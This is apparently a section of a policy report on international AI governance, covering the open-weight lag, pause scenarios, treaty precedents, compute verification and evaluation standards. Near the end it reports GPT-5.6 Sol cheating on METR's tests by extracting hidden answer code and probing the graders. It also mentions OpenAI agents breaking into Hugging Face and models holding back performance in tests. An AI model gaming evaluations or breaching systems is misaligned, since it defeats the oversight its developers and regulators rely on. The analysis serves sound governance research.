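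An evaluation by the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at hacking. This is consistent with AISI's finding, since a model can be a few months behind and still much weaker if capabilities jumped in those months. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, using the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so we can't tell from their figures whether the lag has grown since July.

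Headlines are a poor guide to the gap between Chinese and American models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted Dario Amodei's estimate in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities with the release, ten weeks later, of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that rivalled the American leaders on important tests. But the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that the 35 tests Moonshot published included none on hacking or biology and no serious test of mathematics. Kimi K3 did worse than an American model seven months older on Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems. The blogger estimates from preliminary scores that Kimi K3 is 4.4 to 5.3 months behind overall, which agrees fairly well with the institutes' estimates.

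### If the leaders stopped

Suppose the American labs stop at today's frontier on 1 January 2027 and everyone else carries on. If open-weight models are four months behind and keep advancing along the same path at the same speed, they reach that frontier around 1 May. If they are seven months behind, they reach it around 1 August.

The index scores allow a rough check. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between the best open model and the best model overall, and scaling01's trend lines show Moonshot gaining 13.8 points a year and Z.ai 16.2. At 16 points a year, closing an 8-point gap takes six months. The other rows in this table assume different paces, since nobody has measured how followers would respond to a pause.

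| What happens to the followers | Points gained per year | When they reach the leaders' level |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 16 | July 2027 |
| They get more chips | 24 | May 2027 |
| They get fewer chips | 8 | January 2028 |
| They get fewer chips and can no longer learn from the leaders' models | 4 | January 2029 |

Chips matter because the followers have far fewer than the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A lab with less compute can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train its model on the output of theirs. According to Epoch AI, the first two probably don't favour the followers much, because the leaders invent and copy too. Training on the leaders' output could reduce the compute a follower needs by several times, though probably not ten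 times. American export controls therefore affect how long a pause would last, as would the use of chips that American labs no longer needed for training. If cloud companies rented out those chips, the pause could speed up the followers' progress.

If the leaders paused, followers would slow down mainly after catching up. Until then, they would still have most of the help they get from the leaders' models, which would remain on sale. To slow them sooner, the American labs would have to withdraw their best models from many foreign customers, which would cost revenue and annoy governments they might want as members.

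A pause provides more time when it follows an unusually large advance. Kimi K3 was about five months behind the frontier, but scaling01 expects Chinese models to take 8.6 to 11 months from Mythos Preview's release to match it. That forecast relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview, but it can be tested soon because the predicted dates fall between late December 2026 and early March 2027.

The United States could probably pause for several months before other countries caught up. That is long enough to repair a known flaw or let hospitals and banks update their software, but a permanent limit would need more countries to take part.

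### What changes if China joins

The developers that would catch up first in this example are mostly Chinese. Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have published models near the top of Epoch AI's open-weight rankings. If China joined and its labs stopped too, the remaining developers would be much further behind. The later measurements fit well with Scher and colleagues' guess of six months for an American pause. Their guess of a couple of years for a joint pause is less certain, because nobody has studied the next group of countries as closely.

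China's membership would come too late to restrict models that its labs have already published, and Beijing would need a reason to hold back future ones. Axios says Chinese models are easy to adopt because they have low prices and open weights, so a ban on publishing weights would hurt the labs' business. A ban that applied only above a capability threshold for hacking or biology would not affect most of that business. It would also have to bind American developers of open models, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August that the White House's voluntary framework did not yet cover such models.

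The two governments would also have to agree on where to stop. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. A treaty that stopped each country at its current level would make the American lead permanent, while a shared ceiling at the American level would let Chinese labs catch up. China would prefer the shared ceiling, and the United States would have to decide whether keeping a lead of several months matters more than having China in the treaty.

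### Three earlier regimes

| | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol | Financial Action Task Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 191 parties, but not India, Pakistan or Israel | Every UN member | About 40 members; more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards |
| Speed | Opened for signature in 1968, in force in 1970; China and France joined in 1992 | Adopted in 1987, in force in 1989, universal by 2009 | Founded in 1989, first standards in 1990 |
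| Enforcement | Inspectors report violations; the Security Council may act, subject to veto | Members restrict trade with outsiders and help members that fall behind | Members review each other and publish lists of weak countries, which banks then treat with caution |
| Reason to join | Security, and help with civilian nuclear power | Trade, and money for the cost of complying | Access to the world's banks |

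The Montreal Protocol has the best record of the three. It changed the payoffs in Barrett's model for both staying out and joining, because a country that stayed out lost trade in the controlled chemicals and a poor country that joined could get help. Governments agreed on a fund for developing countries in 1990, and China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. But chemical companies could sell substitutes, which made giving up the old products fairly cheap. No lab can offer a safe substitute that does everything a frontier model does, so restraint in AI may mean giving up much more.

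The Task Force was the fastest, producing its first standards within a year. Its approach would suit incident reporting or model testing, where early rules are useful even if incomplete. But an AI version would need a penalty comparable to losing access to foreign banks.

IPS Journal suggests a way to hold many countries to their promises without requiring identical laws. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, a technical body assesses each country, and the members approve the assessment by "consensus minus one", so the country under review can't block it. The members also ask for "functional equivalence", meaning that their laws can differ but should have comparable results. An AI agreement could copy both rules. Deciding who should represent each state would be harder. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, brings together officials with roughly the same job, but few countries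 have an AI ministry, and none of those ministries can investigate or penalise companies.

### What is wrong with the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The objections to the analogy in this literature are mostly about the technology. Companies use AI throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon is one kind of military device. Inspectors can look for uranium more easily than for software. States ran the early nuclear programmes, but private companies lead in AI, and their models change faster than institutions do. The bombing of Hiroshima also left governments in little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons, and they don't yet agree to that extent about AI. Even proposals that treat chips as the uranium of AI have a gap, because a finished model's weights can spread without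 any chips changing hands, a problem with no close nuclear equivalent.

Several writers also doubt that the IAEA, the institution people most often want to copy, is a good model. It has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and many of the works Hatz reviews conclude that governments should combine parts of several institutions instead of copying one.

Hatz still finds the nuclear comparison useful, often because the two fields differ. It supplies ideas such as deterrence, makes bold proposals easier to discuss, and helps people avoid plans that have already failed. The failed plan most relevant to membership is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear work. According to one of the works, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once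 both superpowers could destroy each other and preferred to keep the weapons from spreading. On this view, China will refuse a deal that locks in the American lead, and a wider treaty has to wait until Washington and Beijing both see restraint as stabilizing.

Hatz's sample probably somewhat favours comparing AI with nuclear weapons. She included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so writers who thought the comparison pointless were less likely to qualify. The lesson of the Baruch Plan also rests on one case, in which the Cold War was already beginning. It gives us reason to expect trouble over a treaty that freezes the American lead, but we can't infer from it that China would accept any particular alternative.

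One proposal in the review, "NPT+", would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, set norms for its use and share its benefits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made a similar offer when it promised civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

### What members could offer

The United Nations' version of this offer is the Global Fund for AI. Its expert group recommended such a fund, and in the Global Digital Compact governments asked Secretary-General António Guterres for voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). His July 2025 report aimed at a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" for every country, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. In a speech, he mentioned computing credits, shared regional centres and fellowships (United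 Nations). In February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026).

When Guterres spoke in Barbados on 23 November, the fund was still a proposal, but a UN-backed training network already had 27 centres in five regions (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor would have to raise the money.

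At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 Nvidia H100s, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 chips. Split equally among the 118 states that had endorsed none of the Advisory Body's seven initiatives, it would give each about $25 million, enough for roughly 800 chips if nothing were spent on electricity or staff. A country could use those chips to run and test models for its health service. But even at full speed, they would take about 20 years to perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI speculatively attributes to Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

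The fund's more basic weakness as an inducement is that a state would not have to accept any safety rule to receive the help Guterres describes with skills, data and computing power. That is a good way to run an aid programme, but it gives states no new reason to join a treaty. The Montreal Protocol's fund covered the cost of compliance, and an AI fund could likewise pay for a national testing institute or for the staff who report incidents.

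Justen, in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, sets out what the United States could offer in exchange for safety commitments:

- **Model access.** Other governments could use advanced models through a monitored connection. The supplier could limit the access to a medical model, for example, or to one a few generations old, and could filter the answers or cut off a user who broke the rules.
- **Compute.** Members could get processing time for running models but not for training them.
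- **Money.** Payments could be a fixed sum or a share of AI profits. As an illustration, 1% of the $65 billion in annualised revenue that Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, attribute to Anthropic would be $650 million a year.
- **Security and influence.** Members could get help against cyberattacks, or a part in deciding how labs test their models.

Most of these incentives leave the balance of power roughly as it is, and Justen calls them benefit-sharing. To persuade a state to give up something as important as its own frontier programme, the United States might have to share power, for example by handing over model weights or giving that state a veto over the release of new models. Small states without such a programme could settle for less, but China probably wouldn't.

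Every offer also has to be believable. A supplier can safely offer monitored access because it can switch that access off in an afternoon, but this also makes it risky for the recipient to rely on. Justen suggests building trust through small reversible steps, a treaty that Congress ratifies, or valuable assets held by a third party and forfeited by whoever breaks the deal. He concedes that these may fail if one country's AI becomes so powerful that it could break its promises with few consequences. China therefore has a reason to prefer a deal while its AI is still fairly close to that of the United States.

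### Whether sharing spreads the danger

Inducements can undermine the agreement they are meant to secure. Justen notes that the American "Atoms for Peace" programme, which shared civilian nuclear technology, may have helped nuclear weapons spread. Even the modest fund carries a similar risk, because 800 H100s running at full speed could reach 10^24 FLOP, the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, in about two weeks. A government might also speed up its AI programme so that others will pay it more to stop.

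Wider access to advanced AI could make it easier to attack software. Developers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. In an experiment Epoch AI reported in October, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes in the Firefox browser to build attacks that need only one click from the victim. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Supporters of open models reply that the victims need these tools too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the OpenAI breach, and its head, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, another expert in the article, calls this overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. His argument is stronger when defenders need time to install a fix, and Delangue's is stronger when they need only the tool itself, as Hugging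 Face did.

This objection applies mostly to sharing weights, which nobody can take back, and to handing over chips without conditions. It applies much less to monitored access, where the supplier can refuse a request or close an account. Such access could even be more attractive because open models take a few months to catch up with closed ones. During those months, members could let one another's hospitals, banks and power companies use the best closed models to find their own weaknesses. Barbados would gain some protection, and attackers would find it harder to use a careless bank there against the rest of the financial system.

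### Aid without a vote

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council in September that developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms" they had little part in shaping. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) also reports that 128 delegations raised AI in that month's UN debate, up from five delegations four years earlier. Guterres had made the same demand in Shanghai in July, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Berker, 2026).

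A country can receive chips, training and cheap access to models and still have no say over a lab whose mistakes could harm it. The legitimacy argument for including that country in international governance therefore still applies, whether or not it has a frontier lab of its own.

The Montreal Protocol offers a compromise between one vote for each state and control by the donors. If its members can't reach consensus on its fund, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, so neither group can outvote the other. The United States and China would probably refuse such a rule for their own training runs, but they could more easily accept it for an AI fund and for access to shared models. If a supplier needed both majorities to cut off a member, except in an emergency, poorer states would have some power and the promise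 of access would be easier to believe.

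## Whether compliance can be checked, and by whom

A supplier can cut off a country for breaking an agreement only if somebody notices the breach. Fear of hidden cheating also keeps governments from making agreements. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on monitoring data centres. How well anyone could check whether China had stopped depends on what the agreement forbids.

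### What an inspector would have to find out

If states limit how much compute may go into training a model, inspectors have to find the AI chips and then establish that none are being used for a forbidden training run. The chips leave physical traces, because they come from a handful of factories, sit in buildings, draw power and give off heat. It is much harder to see what they are doing. Training a model and answering customers' questions both consist of basic arithmetic, so a power reading is a poor way to distinguish them.

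If developers must test models before release, inspectors will have records to check but few physical traces, because a test takes far less compute than training. They need to confirm that the developer ran the agreed tests properly and then released the same model. A public release is easy to notice, but a company can use a model internally without telling anyone, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. To show that the tested and released models are the same, the developer can compute a short code, called a hash, from the model's parameters and software during the test and again once customers are using it. If the hashes match, the models are the same. A match doesn't show that the test was any good, and the developer, or even the model itself, may have deliberately held back the model's performance.

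Restrictions on use are the hardest to check. To enforce a ban on using a model for cyberattacks, an inspector would have to know where every copy is running and what people are asking it to do. A copy is only a file, and nobody can count the copies once a developer has published the weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think the most promising approach is to keep a model's weights in a few closely guarded data centres, so that all use can be monitored. Security there would have to stop even the developer's own staff from taking a copy.

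Compliance with the understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions would be hard for outsiders to check. They may be able to see that a missile was launched, but not whether an officer thought about an AI's recommendation before approving it. Any records are in military facilities, which neither side is likely to let the other inspect.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, divides the inspector's job into four questions. Did the operator do what it declared? Did the declared work follow the rules? Did the declared data centres also do anything undeclared? Are there undeclared data centres? A cheat will exploit whichever of these the inspectors are worst at checking, so even excellent meters at the known sites achieve little if nobody is looking for undeclared ones.

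### Counting chips, watching them and asking people

The table draws on these two reports. The times are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024, and they assume strong support from governments.

| Method | What it detects | What the inspector learns | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips that go missing between the factory and a declared site | Who owns the chips and where they are | Under a year | Millions of chips were sold before any register existed |
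| Data-centre inspection | Chips that someone has added, removed or altered | The size and layout of the site, and far more if inspectors read the code | Under a year | Covers only sites that inspectors know about |
| Monitoring on chips | Where a chip is and, in stronger versions, what it ran | In principle only whether the chip complied | Two to four years for location | A capable state may be able to hack the chip |
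| Monitoring around chips | Work that doesn't match the operator's declaration | Power use or samples of data, which a trusted computer could reduce to a verdict | Under two years for simple power signatures, two to five for secure processors | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
| Intelligence collection | Hidden sites and secret projects | Whatever the agency manages to find | Already in use | Other states can't easily check the evidence |
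| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Answers to agreed questions, if the rules are narrow | Under a year | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |

New chips are fairly easy to register, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, but existing chips are harder. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

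Inspectors at a declared site would compare a random sample of serial numbers with the register, then leave cameras and monitor the exits so that chips can't be removed unnoticed between visits. The START treaty on nuclear arms provided for similar monitoring of what went in and out. Inspectors could do all this without examining a model. But the simplest way to find out what the chips are doing is to read the code, which is among a lab's most valuable secrets.

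Inspectors could instead restrict the cables between chips, allowing fast communication within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow communication with the rest of the world. This would hinder training a large model across thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging large updates, but a much smaller group could still write text for customers by itself. Scher and Thiergart thought that this could be ready in under a year and would need no access to code. However, it might make generating images and video impractical, and it could stop working if researchers found ways to train with less communication.

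Monitoring built into the chips could in theory provide more evidence of compliance while exposing less confidential information. A chip could sign a record of each program it ran, using a secret key that its owner can't read. It could also prove roughly where it is by how quickly it answers messages from servers in known places. If the owner extracts the key, however, another computer can impersonate the chip. Baker and colleagues doubt that current designs would hold out against a determined state. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technology. Some such flaws are in the hardware and can be fixed only by replacing the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

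Devices around the chips avoid part of this problem, since the two sides can design simple ones together and fit some to existing machines. Power meters can show whether a data centre is using more power than its declared jobs require. Inspectors can also repeat a random part of a declared training run on a separate computer that both sides trust, and check whether the result is about the same. That computer has to keep the lab's secrets from the inspectors and the inspectors' tests from the lab, and nobody has yet built one to that standard for rival governments. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides trust, but someone would still have to work out from the record whether the cluster had followed the rules.

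Progress on the hardware has been slow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) concludes that the international proposals depend on tools that don't yet exist in a good enough form, including metering in chips and proof of what a training run did. This doesn't refute the 2024 estimates, because they assumed a serious effort.

Verification methods that rely on people need no new hardware. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254, so a secret project of that size would involve many people who could report it. Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, which would make it harder for a government to suppress whistleblowers. A government could respond with a small, closely watched team. These methods also get weaker as AI systems take over more of the engineering, because fewer people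 will know enough to report anything.

### How many chips a state could safely ignore

The smallest cluster that matters can be roughly estimated from how long it would take to reach 10^24 FLOP, the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty against superintelligence. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed, 1,000 chips would take about 30 days and 100 chips about 300 days.

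The next table extends the example to larger clusters and to 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit that Koopmanschap and Barten found in four proposed agreements. The last column is also based on their analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

| Chips | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 300 days | 800 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
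| 1,000 | 1 MW | 30 days | 80 years | Cooling like a hospital's or a supermarket's |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 8 years | Large cooling plant, usually visible to satellites |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 10 months | Hard to conceal |

The smallest site that satellites find reliably could exceed the lower limit in three days. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that. Intelligence agencies may do better than this one piece of public research, but a government that is breaking a treaty will try to hide the site. In that case, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

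With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, states would therefore have to declare clusters of far fewer than 100 chips if violations were to be detected before they finished. This makes the draft treaty's figure of 16 H100s seem less excessive. The declaration rule would also have to count all the chips an owner could connect, not just those in one building, because developers are learning to train one model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, which a state might combine into a cluster of 100,000 if it accepted some loss of efficiency. This is also why both authors would rather track chips from the factory than search for suspicious buildings.

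A higher compute limit is much easier to police. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need about four years to reach. Checking a freeze near the 2025 frontier could therefore begin with satellites and a decent register, whereas a return to 10^24 FLOP would require inspectors to account for clusters that fit in a shipping container.

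Small errors at declared sites matter too. If inspectors can explain 95% of the work at a site with 100,000 chips, the unexplained 5% equals the work of 5,000 chips, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in about six days.

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit. The draft treaty assumes that the compute needed for a given ability will keep falling by two-thirds a year. If it does, in two years 100 chips could do in about a month what takes 1,000 chips a month now, and the hidden cluster of 10,000 could match Grok 4 in a little over five months instead of four years. States could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring more and smaller clusters under inspection. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to gain time for defences, and don't expect it to hold back a given ability indefinitely.

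The draft treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors can't detect ideas directly, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers need compute to test them and that few people can push the frontier forward. It also predicts that AI will automate much of this research. Inspectors would then have fewer researchers to interview and would probably have to rely more on monitoring compute.

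An agreement also becomes harder to sustain as compute grows, even if algorithms don't improve. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause development while their stock of compute keeps doubling every six months. A country that cheats later in the pause has more compute, so it catches up faster and the other has less time to respond. Monitoring therefore has to become tighter, and eventually it costs more than one of the countries gains from the pause. In Gan's main example, that happens after about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last nearly 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement isn't worth making.

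Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so the figures in months aren't a forecast. The effect of monitoring's cost is the more useful result, since it suggests that research on cheaper monitoring could matter as much as diplomacy. But Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets a country might give away by letting inspectors in. Losing those secrets may matter more to Washington and Beijing.

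### Four possible checkers

| Checker | Access | Independence | Secrecy | Acceptable to states without their own intelligence services? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival states | Intelligence without permission, inspections only by agreement | Eager to find violations, perhaps too eager | Poor, since the inspector may also be a spy | Only when the rival's interests match theirs |
| International agency | Whatever the treaty grants | Good, if no member controls its staff or budget | Depends on its staff and technology | Yes, especially if they can see the evidence |
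| National institutes | Voluntary in Britain, backed by law in the EU | Independent of the lab but not of their own government | Fairly good | Partly, if institutes share results |
| Auditors hired by companies | Potentially deep, but within limits the company accepts | Weak if the company chooses and pays them | Good from the company's point of view | Hardly |

Rivals have the strongest reason to check each other's compliance closely. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear arsenals directly, while the IAEA checks a much larger group of states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country without good intelligence could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, because each would want to catch the other breaking the rules. That is plausible for a secret training run, but much less reassuring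 for Barbados if an American AI agent breaks into one of its banks, since China may not notice or care. The two powers might also agree to keep quiet about an accident that embarrassed them both.

An agency could give every member the same findings, and it is the only one of the four whose job would be to serve them all. But it would need help from national intelligence agencies, which have often alerted the IAEA to violations, because few states would allow an international body to spy on them. Members therefore have to decide how the agency will test a tip from a government that has its own reasons for making an accusation. The agency's own inspection would convince the other members more than a classified file they can't read.

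National institutes already know how to test models, but they are limited by their funding and their dependence on the labs. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, notes that Britain gave its institute £100 million over two years, less than the big technology companies spend in a week. It also says that regulators mostly rely on what developers report or on voluntary access. In Europe, however, the Commission can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under either arrangement, the rest of the world would learn little about a secret project run by the institute's own government.

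Company auditors can get closest to a lab's daily work, as METR's embedded evaluators at Anthropic show. METR takes no funding from Anthropic, which removes one conflict of interest. Auditors can help establish whether a lab tested the model it released, but not that its government has no hidden data centre. A foreign government also has little reason to trust an auditor the company picked.

These methods can be combined. Auditors or national institutes could check models at the labs, while an international agency keeps the chip register and inspects a sample of sites, including some where the national institute found nothing wrong. Rival states would keep spying on each other whatever the agreement said, and could pass what they found to the agency. The agency would still need the right to investigate these reports itself, because otherwise small states would have to decide which great power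 to believe.

### Whether the United States or China would admit inspectors

Chatham House thinks enforceable agreements are politically unworkable for both China and the United States at present. It argues that China can't accept a rule that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to limit its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home.

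The Chinese objection, as Chatham House describes it, applies to only some of the methods. Inspectors can count chips, watch exits and check cables without seeing a model's weights. The objection is strongest for mandatory testing before release, because somebody has to run the model. Secure hardware could run the tests and disclose only the result, and the British institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. But China and the United States may need stronger safeguards than a company and a friendly government do.

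The argument about American incentives is weaker. Washington can regulate OpenAI without a treaty, but it would need one to regulate DeepSeek. Bessent's stated reason for rejecting a pause was that China wouldn't join, and Chinese state media wanted proof that any rules would bind American companies. Both governments are asking for something that verification could provide, but neither has offered to let the other carry out inspections.

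During the Cold War, enemies agreed to inspections and even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. AI may be harder to inspect in one respect, because a look at training code might give away the method, while counting missiles reveals little about how to build them. According to earlier research that Gan cites, arms control has been rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can make a country less secure.

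Scher and Thiergart reply that access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors who can read all the code don't need a perfect chip that reports on itself. This is correct as engineering, but governments are least willing to give this kind of access. Better technology would help more with the politics, because it would let governments prove compliance without revealing as much. Scher and Thiergart also don't expect today's methods to withstand a superintelligent system trying to defeat them.

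Partial checks are a better answer for now. A register of new chips, satellite searches, protected whistleblowers and ordinary spying would require little access to the labs. Together they might support a temporary freeze near the current frontier, where cheating takes a lot of hardware. They couldn't support a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and they would provide little evidence of whether a lab had tested its model properly. In an emergency, a shutdown is the easiest thing to verify at a known site, although it would also cut off the hospitals and businesses that depend on that site.

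Partial checks will also produce ambiguous results, such as a power reading slightly too high for the declared work. Baker and colleagues propose responding first with a request for an explanation, then with a focused investigation, a temporary shutdown of the cluster or a partial penalty. Washington and Beijing could agree on these steps before either accuses the other of a violation. They could also test the verification methods at one data centre each, using old chips and a model whose details are no longer secret, and invite each other's engineers to try to evade the checks.

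## The technical standards that any arrangement would need

A technical standard is a document in which specialists agree how to measure, test or describe something, so that people working separately get comparable results. Without one, two engineers could inspect the same data centre and report different amounts of training compute because they counted different operations.

A principle states an aim, such as keeping AI under human control. A law creates a duty, such as testing a model before releasing it, and usually sets a penalty for failing to do so. A standard specifies which tests to run, under what conditions, and how to score them. Standards are usually voluntary, but once a government refers to one in a law, the methods chosen by the committee that wrote it can determine whether a company may sell its product.

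Rules for advanced AI could draw on standards for counting compute, running evaluations, setting capability thresholds, reporting incidents and giving evaluators secure access.

### Counting compute

A common estimate of a language model's training compute uses its number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk.

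Suppose the developer first used a model of the same size to write 10 trillion tokens of training text. This takes about two operations per parameter for each token, adding 2 × 10^24 FLOP and bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The model exceeds the limit only if this preparation counts.

An inspector who can't see the model might estimate the computation used in training by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Chips rarely reach their top speed in training. If they averaged 40% of it and the inspector assumed 100%, a training run of 9 × 10^24 operations would be counted as 2.25 × 10^25. Many chips also calculate faster when they use less precise numbers, so the standard has to specify whether a less precise operation counts as much as a more precise one.

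The European Commission has answered some of these questions in its guidelines for the AI Act, which count the generation of training data and allow estimates from either the model or the hardware. The United States and China have no common method. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a lower limit for further training of an existing model than for training a new one, so it would also need to define when changing an old model amounts to building a new one.

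### Running evaluations

An evaluation standard has to define the ability being tested, the model version, the tools and time the model gets, and the scoring method. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which links government institutes from nine countries and the EU, published its first guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests, in which software marks the answers. It recommends that evaluators mark every model in the same way, but allows them to vary the instructions and settings to find the best a model can do. It also recommends that they report those settings, keep full records and state how uncertain the result is.

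The guidance also tries to stop evaluators from scoring a model on the same questions they used to adjust its instructions, which the network considers one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Instructions adjusted until a model does well on certain questions may suit only those questions. NAAIMES suggests using two to five questions for early trials and 70–80% of the full set for adjustments, and keeping the rest unseen until the end.

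This advice is useful for an ordinary benchmark, but it leaves out much of what matters for loss of control, including tests of agents, of safeguards, and of how a model tends to behave. The members plan to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Agents are harder to test partly because they can cheat. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that an agent completes half the time, not how long the agent can keep running. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source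 code that described the expected answer, and in others it hid attacks in its draft submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

Imagine a treaty that restricts any model with a 50% horizon of 24 hours or more. METR's results would then give different verdicts on the same model:

| What METR does with detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Under a 24-hour limit |
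|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Passes |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fails |
| Counts it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Fails |

Agreeing on how to treat cheating would not be enough. The first two intervals both include 24 hours, so the burden of proof could decide the case even if everyone accepted METR's data. If the regulator had to show that a model was over the limit, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass on both intervals, because their lower ends are 5 and 13 hours. It would fail on both if the developer had to show that the model was under the limit, because the upper ends would then matter.

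None of the three ways of handling cheating is clearly right for a safety limit, and METR considers none of its figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly, and it ignores the skill needed to break into the test. Counting it as success credits the model with work it hasn't shown it can do. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which were among the most informative. A standard could require evaluators to publish all three figures, close the loopholes and repeat the affected tasks.

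Even when the scoring method stays the same, a model's result can change with the software around it, called a harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long exchanges. These are the best results from each harness, at different reasoning settings. With both at the highest setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the difference.

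ARC Prize publishes both because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it. The two are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness.

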